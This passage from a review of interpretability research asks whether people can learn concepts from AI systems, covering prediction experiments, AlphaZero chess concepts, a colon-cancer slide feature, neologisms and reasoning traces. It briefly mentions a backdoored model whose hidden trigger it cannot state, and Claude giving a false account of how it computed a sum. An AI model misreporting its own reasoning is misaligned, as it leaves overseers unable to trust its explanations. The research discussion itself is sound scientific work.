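Content outside this part isn't necessarily unfamiliar to people. The clearest example is the character count from the line-break experiments. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of limited width, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Replacing any count in the forties with one in the sixties had no effect on the break. When asked how long the line was, the model answered 46, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same replacement changed the answer to 65. So the model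 can use a count that people readily understand without putting it in a form it can report.

The lens also misses some familiar concepts because it covers only single words and word pieces. "Prompt injection", a trick in which outside text gives a model unwanted instructions, appears as two separate entries. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) develops a readout for such longer names. At some points the researchers could not make sense of the top words. They suggest that this could be noise from the averaging, concepts without a one-word name, or meaningful content that they failed to recognise. Only the last could involve a concept that people lack, and even then the researchers may have overlooked a familiar one.

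### What the unexplained variance means

Descriptions in English explain 60 to 80% of the variance in a model's states, while word directions explain at most 10%. The first figure is higher because it measures how well a trained reconstructor can restore a state from several hundred words or word pieces, and the reconstructor can fill in anything that usually goes with what the text mentions. The 10% covers only the part of the state that lies along the word directions themselves.

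A lens's word directions can account for much less of a layer's variance than a verbal description does. Suppose a layer has two units, and its state is (3, 1) for every Spanish text and (−3, −1) for every English one, with the two equally common. Suppose too that the lens's directions for "Spanish" and "English" lie along the second unit. The variance is 3² = 9 on the first unit and 1² = 1 on the second, so the word directions account for 10% of the total. A reconstructor given a description such as "this text is in Spanish" can restore both numbers, so it explains all of the variance.

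Variance is also a poor measure of importance, because it measures how much activations differ, not what the differences do. The Anthropic researchers took the pattern of activations that Sonnet 4.5 produces when asked about a concept and split it into the part along word directions, which held 6 to 7% of its variance, and the rest. In a test where the model had to name an item it had thought of, they tried to change the item to another by swapping one part at a time. Swapping the small part moved the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the rest. The unexplained part of a model's activations could likewise matter much more or much less than its share of the variance suggests.

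The 20 to 40% that natural language autoencoders fail to explain is not a measure of what people can't name, because a description of limited length has to leave out many exact quantities, and the share explained was still rising with training. Bazzani and Mossing give three reasons why useful information may be absent from a description, none of which requires a concept that people lack: the state may not contain it, training may not reward mentioning it, or the verbaliser may not have learned to report it yet.

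The figures can also make a model look more understandable than it is. A description may identify a state by the topic of a text but omit an unfamiliar distinction that the model also makes. To find such a distinction, researchers would have to test what the description leaves out, as Pierucci and colleagues propose for xeno-representations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that a model can't put some of the information in its internal states into words. Their example is a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. The model may be unable to state the trigger even when researchers can detect it in the model's activations. But the trigger could be an ordinary phrase that people understand, so a model's inability to name something doesn't show that people lack the concept.

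## Experiments on whether explanations help people predict a model

An accurate explanation is of little use to people who can't understand it, so researchers test understanding by showing people explanations of some of a model's outputs and asking them to predict its output on new cases. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes forward simulation, in which people predict the output for an input, from counterfactual simulation, in which they see one case and predict the model's output for a changed version of that case. Some experiments also test whether people notice the model's errors.

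Researchers can check people's predictions against what the model actually does. Ratings of how clear an explanation is are harder to trust, because people may like an explanation that agrees with what they already believe. Some researchers hide the explanation for a new case during the prediction test, because it may reveal the model's answer.

### Apartment prices with two factors or eight

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum of either two factors (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the predicted prices.

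In the first two experiments, participants guessed the model's price before seeing it. Those who saw the weights of the two-factor model did best. Each bathroom added $350,000 and each square foot $1,000, so the model would price an apartment $550,000 higher than another if it had one more bathroom and 200 more square feet. Participants who saw all eight weights did worst, even compared with those who saw none.

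Seeing the weights also made errors harder to notice. The model ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so it overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. In three of the four experiments, people who saw the weights corrected this price less than people who did not. In the exception, participants estimated every price themselves before they heard about the model. In the last experiment, a warning that the apartment was unusual removed the difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout.

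Every factor in these models had a familiar name, so the poor results with eight weights are a case of too many parts.

### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, studied sets of written rules for feeding or treating aliens, invented so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. In one rule, an alien who is calm, or who is grumpy when it rains, should get dairy or vegetables. The researchers recruited 900 people but analysed data from only 367, mainly because the others had failed the practice questions.

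Each extra line of rules added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly. Each newly defined concept, such as a made-up name for a combination of weather and mood, added about six seconds. Repeating the same conditions in several rules made little difference. None of these changes had a clear effect on accuracy, perhaps because participants were told to put accuracy before speed.

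People also answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a combination of conditions in full than when they gave it a name and defined it on a separate line. This is a problem for Hewitt and colleagues' proposal to coin new words for machine concepts, since a new word takes effort to learn before it saves any. However, the participants had only just seen the names and might have become faster with practice.

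### Heatmaps that show where to look

A heatmap highlights the parts of a picture that most affected a network's answer. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested six ways of making heatmaps on 1,150 people. Participants studied 15 pictures with the network's answers, with or without heatmaps, then predicted its answers for new pictures shown without heatmaps. The table gives the share of correct predictions in the final round.

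| Task | No heatmaps | With heatmaps, by method |
|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 62.9% | 67.9–84.1% |
| Two families of leaves | 78.6% | 79.5–86.3% |
| Kit fox or red fox | 58.8% | 54.1–62.6% |

The husky network unexpectedly relied on the background, such as snow or grass, and a heatmap that highlights the snow is enough to reveal this. With the foxes, no method reliably improved people's predictions. A person who learns that a network uses the ears still doesn't know whether it responds to their width, their shape or something else.

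Colin and colleagues conclude that heatmaps show which parts of an image influence a network's output but not what the network detects there. In support, they found that heatmaps helped people less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike, though this comparison covers only three tasks, which also differed in other ways. They also found that the methods that scored best on a standard measure of faithfulness were not the most useful to people.

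### Better and worse explanations of the same rule

Comparing different methods doesn't show how much accuracy matters, because their heatmaps also look different. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied only the accuracy. They showed 200 people wavy lines that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. A peak at a certain place put a line in class A, and a valley there put it in class B. The place changed from line to line, and other peaks and valleys looked much the same, so people needed the highlighting to find it. In some groups, the researchers shifted the highlighting so that it only partly covered that place.

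| Overlap with the right place | Correct predictions | Participants who named the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Even with perfect highlighting, participants fell into two groups, with 23 of the 51 predicting at least 80% of cases correctly and many of the others scoring close to the 50% expected from guessing. The rule fits in one short sentence and uses two familiar concepts, so neither a missing concept nor too many parts can explain why so many people failed. As with the foxes, they knew where to look but did not work out what mattered there.

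Only 12 of the 23 participants who predicted well named the right rule, so good predictions were not proof of understanding either. The other 11 may have learned to respond to the right shape without being able to describe it, much as people recognise a handwritten 5 without knowing how.

### Predicting complex algorithms from examples

People can sometimes predict a very complex system without an explanation. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed 1,250 participants political posts that one of 25 algorithms had ranked. After practicing with feedback, participants predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher.

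Popowski and colleagues expected people to succeed only if an algorithm met three conditions. Its concept had to come to mind easily ("available"), form a single idea ("compact") and be applied by the algorithm much as a person would apply it ("aligned"). Participants were right 85% of the time for the five algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% for the rest, where guessing would give 50%. One of the five ranked texts by writing quality, as judged by the language model GPT-4o. An algorithm that ranked texts by the share of commas among their punctuation marks did not meet all three conditions, although a few lines of code could produce that ranking.

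These conditions match the failures of explanation described earlier fairly well. The comma ranking depends on an unexpected factor, while a ranking that combines views, likes, toxicity and factual tone has too many parts. An algorithm that isn't aligned is like the image network whose "animal" dimension also responded to cages. The experiment can't show what happens when people lack a concept, because every ranking used factors that have names.

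The alignment result also comes partly from the experiment's design. The researchers made some rankings unaligned by adding random noise, which nobody could have predicted even after working out the rule. A person who predicts GPT-4o's ratings of writing quality knows that the ratings resemble their own, but not how the model produces them.

### Explanations written by language models

Language models can explain their own answers in fluent prose. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict how GPT-4, a model from 2023, would answer yes-or-no questions. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to one question, such as whether all birds fly, and predicted its answer to a related one, such as whether some birds fly. They predicted first without the model's explanation and then with it.

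The explanations raised accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They helped most when they stated a criterion that also settled the second question. Sometimes they misled people. One participant inferred from a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

When Hong and Roth gave the same kind of task to language models instead of people, the explanations improved accuracy by about 15 percentage points for a stronger model and 30 for a weaker one. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also found that a model's explanations of itself help other models predict it. The explanations therefore contain useful information, but people may not extract it as well as another model can.

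How much explanations help also depends on the type of task. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations helped people predict how a model would summarise news, but left much room for improvement in predicting its medical suggestions.

Experiments with people are expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models instead. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found that these models often solved the original task themselves and largely ignored the explanations. To prevent this, the researchers replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_0". The best-scoring explanation was then the hidden name, such as "surgeon", which revealed what the label meant but nothing about how the classifier worked.

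### Working memory and chunks

Working memory holds the information a person is currently using. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put its capacity at about seven items. Many psychologists now prefer a lower figure of about three to five, which Nelson Cowan proposed in 2001 for when people can't rehearse or group the items. A model with two factors fits within either limit, and one with eight exceeds both.

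An item can be a group of smaller parts, called a chunk. Lage and colleagues give the example of the letters CIAFBINSA, which are hard to remember individually but easy as CIA, FBI and NSA. Popowski and colleagues describe a classic study in which expert chess players could reconstruct a board after a brief look better than novices could, because the experts saw groups of pieces rather than separate ones. Social media users may likewise treat likes, views and reposts as one thing, "engagement", and a lawyer may treat the whole of hate speech law as a single concept.

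Grouping parts of a model into chunks preserves accuracy only if the model treats the parts of each chunk alike. In Burrell's spam filter, "our" and "click" have weights of about 0.50 and 0.46. A person could remember both as "sales words" with a weight of 0.48 and be off by only 0.02 for each. Adding "Nigeria", whose weight is close to zero, would lower the group's average to 0.32, which is far from all three weights. A large network may have patterns that experts could learn to see as chunks, but its design doesn't guarantee them.

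### Paper, software and teams

Writing information down lets people use more of it than they can hold in memory, but using more takes longer. In the experiment with rules about aliens, the rules stayed on the screen, and people given ten lines took longer than people given two but were not clearly less accurate.

Anyone with a calculator and the eight weights could predict the apartment model's output exactly, though they might not understand the model any better. Software can also direct people's attention, as the warning about the unusual apartment did.

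None of these experiments tested teams, but the structure of a model limits how far a team can divide the work. If the model is a weighted sum of eight factors, eight people could each calculate one factor's contribution and then add up their results. If the effect of each factor depends on the others, there are already 28 pairs to consider, and nobody can work out their factor's effect without looking at the other factors. Someone also has to turn the team's findings into an account that one person can follow, so the explanation is still limited by what one person can understand.

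### Confidence without accuracy

In Hong and Roth's experiment, GPT-4's explanations raised people's average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while accuracy rose by two percentage points. Some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing the questions a second time. In the experiment with wavy lines, each group saw only one kind of explanation. The group with the least accurate highlighting predicted the AI barely better than chance, yet 37% of them agreed that they understood how it worked. With perfect highlighting, 59% agreed. Across all groups, Baer and colleagues found a correlation of at most 0.24 between people's ratings of the explanations and the accuracy of their predictions.

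Psychologists call a related effect the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand how something works until they have to explain it in detail. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes research that applies this idea to AI and argues that simplified explanations of single decisions can lead people to overestimate how well they understand the model. Burrell anticipated this problem when warning about short lists of top words.

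False confidence can also lead to worse decisions. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations made people more likely to accept a language model's answers, whether right or wrong. When the model gave a wrong answer with an explanation, participants answered correctly 17.2% of the time, less often than when it gave no explanation. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions but did not improve their average accuracy.

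Explanations don't always have this effect. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gave people questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, along with a model's answers. Participants answered 72.5% of the questions correctly when they saw the model's explanations and 48.5% when they saw only its answers, while the model by itself got 60% right. Explanations possibly helped because people can check an argument about an LSAT question against the question itself. But even with explanations, participants corrected fewer than half of the model's errors. These studies measure the quality of decisions, so a person could do well in them by judging the argument without knowing how the model produced it.

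### Explanations that nobody has tried

People may fail a prediction test because the explanation is poor. A sentence about peaks and valleys would probably have helped many of the participants who failed with the wavy lines. For the foxes, researchers could add a description of the shape that matters, or pairs of pictures that differ only in the ears. If these failed too, there would still be other explanations to try, so no number of failed attempts can prove that a model is beyond human understanding.

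Most participants were also members of the public who spent only minutes on the task. Colin and colleagues estimated that their experiment took five to eight minutes, and the median in the wavy-line experiment was just over twelve. People don't expect to learn chess or radiology that quickly, and the grandmasters who learned ideas from a chess program already had years of training.

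## Attempts to teach people concepts found in machines

Researchers have tried to teach chess grandmasters and pathologists distinctions extracted from neural networks, and professional Go players have been learning from programs since 2016. Researchers have also proposed naming machine concepts so that people can talk about them.

### Extracting a concept from a chess program

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, while a search explores how the game might continue. Although AlphaZero never saw a human game, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that its network represents many human chess concepts. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025)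 looked for concepts that people do not have.

Schut and colleagues selected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger, chose different moves. In each position, the search favours one line of play and rejects others. They assumed that some concept explains this choice and that a weighted sum of activations in one layer measures the concept. They looked for weights that made the sum at least as high at each step of the favoured line as at the same step of the rejected ones. Many sets of weights meet this condition, so they took the set with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to leave most weights at zero.

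Suppose a layer has two units. After the first move, their activations are 3 and 1 in the preferred line and 1 and 1 in the rejected line. After the second, they are 4 and 2 in the preferred line and 2 and 3 in the rejected line. The differences are (2, 0) and (2, −1). The weights must score the preferred line at least 1 higher than the rejected line each time, which rules out setting every weight to zero. The smallest weights that do this are 0.5 and 0, so the concept depends only on the first unit. Any other position in which these weights give AlphaZero's preferred line the higher score is another example of the concept.

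This procedure produced many candidate concepts, including familiar ones and some that applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues first tested whether another network could learn each concept. They used an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the example positions. They trained it on some examples and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

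The researchers then recorded the network's activations for 17,184 positions from grandmasters' games and the same number from AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games reproduced the concept's weights more accurately than patterns from human games did. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, leaving 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original candidates.

The second filter is a rough test of whether people lack a concept. A pattern may be rare in human games because nobody has thought of it, or because players know about it and avoid it. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, points out that people with limited time and energy often choose safer moves than AlphaZero does.

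### Four grandmasters

The participants were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, each of whom has won a world championship title. Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts. For each concept, they tried to find AlphaZero's move in four puzzles, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and then tried four new puzzles. Nobody described the concepts to them or said which puzzles belonged together.

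| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The 2023 version gives the last score as 44%, which would be 7 of 16. It gives the number of puzzles each grandmaster saw as 36 to 48, but this includes the ones they studied in the middle phase, so each score is based on only 12 to 16 puzzles.

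Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error (a measure of how much such an average varies by chance) of 0.12, but the counts imply that it was at least 0.32. The gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors. Luck alone is still an unlikely explanation, but the result is much less certain than the published figure suggests.

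The grandmasters were given different puzzles before and after studying the concepts. The researchers divided the puzzles at random, but there were so few that the second set could easily have been slightly less difficult. There was also no control group, and the grandmasters may have just learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but doubt that it matters much for players who routinely look for such moves. In their experiments with neural networks, student networks trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less than those trained on examples of a concept. A similar comparison, with a second group of grandmasters studying random positions, would have helped here.

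Some of the scores may also understate what the grandmasters learned. In the final phase, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one, which counted as a wrong answer.

### A concept learned and a concept missed

One grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for a concept at first, and two of four afterwards. In one of the early puzzles, AlphaZero moves a bishop to attack, provokes Black into pushing a pawn, and retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster would have put it immediately. The pawn's new position weakens the defence of Black's king. In one continuation, this lets White give up the queen, which players value at nine points, for a bishop and a knight worth six. If the pawn had stayed where it was, White would be losing. In another puzzle, AlphaZero prepares to advance the pawn in front of its own king, which the grandmaster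 called "not natural".

In the final phase, the same grandmaster found a bishop move that forces a rook onto a passive square before White starts an attack on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's and exploiting weaknesses. They admit that what the examples have in common is not obvious.

The parts of this concept all have names, and grandmasters have long known about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but the combination surprised them. The combination fits the researchers' definition of superhuman knowledge, which includes new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge. Still, the case is weak evidence that people lacked a concept, and better evidence that an expert can learn to recognise something that no one can define.

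Another concept involved gaining space on the board, even if it meant giving up a pawn. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before studying and explained afterwards why the plan worked, but had missed a subtle queen move later in the line. In a new puzzle, the grandmaster considered AlphaZero's pawn advance but rejected it because it let Black keep an extra pawn, which AlphaZero's plan allowed. Schut and colleagues conclude that the player did not learn the concept, and suggest that AlphaZero gives more weight to space and active pieces than people do. The player evidently understood the general idea but had difficulty judging when extra space matters more than a pawn.

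The study cannot show how many of AlphaZero's concepts are beyond people, because the researchers kept only those that another network could learn. The 97.6% they discarded doesn't measure this either, because it included familiar concepts and noise, and a person might learn something that the student network could not. The method also misses concepts that a weighted sum of activations cannot capture. Still, experts seem to have learned at least some of the concepts, which came from late layers of the network. The layer-by-layer chess study had found human concepts hard to detect in the late layers of a different program.

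### Go after AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Its 37th move in the second game astonished Lee and the commentators, and AlphaGo won both the game and the match. Schut and colleagues use the move as their main example of knowledge that only a machine has. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo had recognised a general pattern on the board that people had not thought of and still do not understand.

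A single move is weak evidence that AlphaGo used a general concept. It could have chosen the move because of a pattern that applies to many games, or because its search found that the move worked in that one position. To tell these apart, researchers would have to find other positions in which the same internal feature led to a similar move, as Schut and colleagues did with chess.

*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a Go program to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. Their moves improved significantly after programs became better than people at Go. Players also made more moves that nobody had played before in the same situation, and these new moves became more closely associated with good play.

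Professionals have therefore learned something from the programs, on a much larger scale than in the chess experiment. But the comparison covers different periods, so other changes in professionals' training could have contributed. Play was also measured against a program's standard, so the result shows that people play more like a program, which they could do partly by memorising its moves.

### A pattern in cancer slides

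In medicine, researchers can check a machine's distinction against what happens to patients. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict from microscope slides whether patients with bowel cancer would die of it. They did not specify which features the network should use. It achieved an AUC of about 0.7 for five-year survival, where guessing would give 0.5.

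Facts that doctors already record, such as the patient's age and how far the tumour had spread, explained only 18% of the variance in the network's scores. To find out what else mattered, Wulczyn and colleagues used a second network to sort small pieces of the slides into 200 groups by appearance. The amounts of tissue in these groups explained 73 to 80% of the variance, and the amounts in just ten of them explained about 60%. Three pathologists then described those ten groups.

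The kind of tissue with by far the highest risk score consisted of small clusters of abnormal tumour cells next to fat. The researchers named it the tumour adipose feature. They asked two pathologists and three other people to pick it out in 200 images, and all five were right at least 87% of the time. The most accurate of them, at 95.5%, was not a pathologist.

L’Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*, tested whether pathologists could use the feature in ordinary work. Two pathologists studied examples, practised on some cases together, and then separately examined slides from 258 patients at another hospital without knowing who had survived. They agreed 90% of the time on whether the feature was widespread. After adjustment for cancer stage, patients in whom it was widespread died at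 1.87 times the rate of patients without it, with a margin of error from 1.23 to 2.85. Smaller amounts made no clear difference.

This test is more demanding than the chess puzzles, because the pathologists' judgements predicted deaths, whereas the grandmasters only had to match AlphaZero's choices. But it is a less direct test of whether people understood the network, because the groups of images came from a second network, and a kind of tissue can correlate with high risk scores without being what the first network responds to. Between 20 and 27% of the variance also remained unexplained.

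People had the concepts to describe this feature, since a pathologist knows what tumour cells and fat look like. In 2021, the year Wulczyn and colleagues published their results, pathologists in Germany independently noticed it too, describing areas where tumour cells touch fat with no other tissue in between. Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024) compared the two definitions in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*. Of 175 published images of the machine's feature, 67% also met the human definition, including all 25 of the most typical images. None of 125 images without the machine's feature met it.

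The definitions differ mainly because the machine's feature includes cases in which a little tissue separates the tumour from the fat. Reitsam and colleagues found no significant link between the machine's feature and survival in patients whose tumours had no direct contact with fat, so the human definition may be more useful. In *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues (2026) combined results from seven groups totalling 5,932 patients. Patients whose tumours had direct contact with fat died of their cancer at 1.77 times the rate of the others. All the studies used past cases, and the researchers call for tests that follow new patients.

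The tumour adipose feature is therefore an unexpected predictor, like buying birdseed, which predicted who would repay a credit card. It takes one sentence to describe, but most pathologists had not been looking for it. Wulczyn and colleagues mention several possible reasons why it predicts survival, including obesity and some effect of the fat cells on the tumour.

### The case for new words

The German pathologists first called their finding SARIFA, short for "Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas". The 2026 study proposes "tumour–adipocyte contact" because it is clearer. This descriptive name was possible because tumours and adipocytes already had names. Hewitt and colleagues propose new words, or neologisms, for machine concepts that have no such short description.

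One of their reasons is that words which survive in a language tend to have a useful level of detail. Nobody needs a word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table, and "thing" is too general to convey much. Similarly, an account of every weight in a network is too detailed, and a test that looks only at its outputs is too general. Words also combine, so a person who knows "house" and "boat" can make sense of "houseboat". A heatmap or a list of activations cannot be combined with "not" or "very" in a sentence.

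They also think a new word would protect researchers from seeing what they hope to see. In 2017 OpenAI researchers found a single activation that tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, which became known as the "sentiment neuron". That name suggests the network has the human concept of sentiment. A new name would remind people that they still have to find out how the network's concept differs from the human one. The image network's "animal" dimension illustrates the risk, because it was also high for cages.

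Hewitt and colleagues argue that the gap between human and machine concepts may have narrowed while machines were catching up with people, but is likely to widen once machines do things that nobody knows how to do. They are replying to researchers who expect the gap to disappear as models grow. The studies of convergence described earlier can't settle the disagreement, because they mostly used ordinary objects and captioned pictures rather than tasks at which machines surpass people.

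Others want a complete map of a network's parts. Hewitt and colleagues respond that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, but the map hasn't enabled them to understand it. They also argue that an account with nothing left out has no natural stopping point, since below the units are the computer code, the silicon and finally the atoms. This seems right, but leaving out detail doesn't always require a new word. The clock explanation of modular addition omits most of what the individual weights do, and it uses trigonometry that people have known for centuries.

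Hewitt and colleagues largely concede the most serious objection, that existing words are enough if people are willing to use a lot of them. Their proposal depends on people being able to learn the new words, and they say a new word helps only when the learner can grasp the concept, as grandmasters could grasp AlphaZero's.

### Teaching a new word to a language model

To show how this could work, Hewitt and colleagues added words to the vocabulary of Gemma, an open language model from Google. A model stores each word as a list of numbers called an embedding, so adding a word requires only a new embedding. They trained each new embedding on pairs of answers to prompts containing the word, so that the word made the preferred answer more likely. Because they kept the model's existing weights fixed, it behaves exactly as before when a prompt does not contain the word.

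Some of the words conveyed human wishes to the model. Gemma never complied when the researchers asked for answers of at least several hundred words, but it often did when they replaced "ensure" in the request with a new word. Another new word stood for variety. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a number chosen at random. With the new word, its guesses varied much more.

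Only one word was meant to teach people a concept found in the machine. Gemma answered each question several times and scored its own answers, and the researchers trained a word on the contrast between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. In effect, the word meant "good, according to Gemma". An "extremely good" tiramisu recipe in this sense was gushing and detailed, while an "extremely not good" one was a refusal to give a recipe. Gemma scored the two kinds of answer 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5 on average. This revealed something about the model's preferences, but ordinary words like "gushing" and "refusal" already describe the difference, so the example doesn't involve a concept that needed a new word.

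### Synonyms that work only for machines

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) extended the method in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They taught Gemma 3, a small model with about four billion weights, new words for seven kinds of answer, such as flattering or single-sentence ones. They then prompted it to define the words. Although it was trained only on examples of such answers, it could often produce a definition. For instance, it described one kind, deliberately wrong answers, as "like a digital shrug".

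A definition like this could be made up, so the researchers tested it by putting it into the prompt in place of the new word. They measured how much this closed the gap between the model's normal answers and the training examples. For instance, Gemma's normal answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the single-sentence examples averaged 1.2, so a definition that brought the average down to 2 would close 40.9 / 41.7 = 98% of the gap.

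| Kind of answer | New word | Long definition | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Uses "like" very often | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven kinds | 92% | 83% | 39% |

A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the long definitions by summarizing Gemma's answers to twelve questions. On average, they worked nearly as well as the new words. With "like", however, the new word worked perfectly and the definition did not, so a model can respond to a word without being able to define it. A person who relied on that definition would have a poor idea of the word's effect.

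When Hewitt and colleagues asked for synonyms of the new word for single-sentence answers, some of the suggestions were strange, such as "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The effect was even larger in Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not been trained on the new word. Its median length fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. Another was "unrivaled", which made Gemma's answers more flattering.

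These links between words are more examples of unexpected factors, but people can understand them once they know about them. Anyone can remember that "a lack answer" is a short one, and might even find it reasonable, since a short answer lacks detail. But the links also show that a familiar word can be a misleading explanation. Someone who read that a model's internal state meant "lack" would probably not guess that it made answers short.

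People had also chosen the kinds of answer and could already name them. A more unusual kind was an answer to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than a reference answer. When the prompt used a new word for this kind of answer, Gemma produced one 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the prompt gave five examples instead. A person can state the definition but would find it hard to describe such answers, except to say that some are short.

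### Using a word without understanding it

Hewitt and colleagues say that referring to a concept is different from understanding it. They would count a new word as a success if it lets people communicate something useful to a model, such as a request for an answer that is good by the model's standards but short. This tests whether people can use the word to control the model. A person could use the word for "more probable according to Gemini" without being able to tell which answers fit it, just as someone can order a wine by name and enjoy it every time without being able to pick it out in a blind tasting.

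Recognising new cases is a better sign of understanding. The pathologists could do this with the tumour adipose feature, and the grandmasters could do it to some extent with AlphaZero's concepts, for which they had no words. But someone who recognises a concept may still be unable to explain it. A pathologist who recognises the feature can say that it is a bad sign, but not why, and a grandmaster who finds the right move may not be able to say what it has in common with other moves that use the same concept.

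The experiments with new words measured how models responded, not what people learned. To test whether people had learned a machine concept from a word, researchers could use the training suggested for adversarial images, but with pairs of answers, and then see whether people could tell which answer in a new pair the word had produced. If they did no better than chance after long practice, the word would be useful for controlling the model but would not have explained anything to them.

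## Whether a model's written reasoning and proofs can be understood

People would have less need to learn machine concepts if models produced explanations in words people already know. Reasoning models, which are language models that write out their working before they answer, seem to do this. The written working, called a reasoning trace, can run to dozens of pages, but it is mostly ordinary language, with phrases such as "let me think" and "aha".

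Claude gave its false account of how it added two numbers after it had answered, so the answer could not have depended on that account. A reasoning model writes its reasoning trace before it answers, so the answer can draw on it. But developers typically reward only the right answer when they train these models, so a nonsensical trace that ends in the right answer earns the same reward as a sound one.

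### Mazes solved with irrelevant reasoning

The validity of a long trace in ordinary language is hard to judge because readers can interpret it in several ways. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using traces in which every step has one exact meaning. They used these traces to train small language models from scratch to find routes through mazes of 30 by 30 cells.

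The traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm. For each cell it reaches, A* adds the number of steps from the start to the distance from the goal, ignoring walls. It then explores the cell with the lowest total. Suppose the start is at (1, 3) and the goal at (2, 5). The cell (1, 4) is one step from the start and two from the goal, for a total of 3, while (1, 2) is one step from the start and four from the goal, for a total of 5. A* therefore explores (1, 4) first. The trace records this cell as "create 1 4 c1 c2". A program can replay the whole trace and reject it if, for example, a step enters a wall or the steps don't lead to the route the model gives.

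Each model trained on 500,000 mazes with correct routes. Some models trained without traces, some with the right trace for each maze, and some with traces shuffled so that each maze came with the trace of a search through another maze. The table shows how often the models then found a correct route through new mazes.

| Training mazes | Training traces | New mazes of the same kind | Cave-like mazes |
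|---|---|---|---|
| No loops | None | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| No loops | Right | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| No loops | Shuffled | 83.3% | 11.7% |
| Loops allowed | Right | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| Loops allowed | Shuffled | 89.1% | 95.4% |

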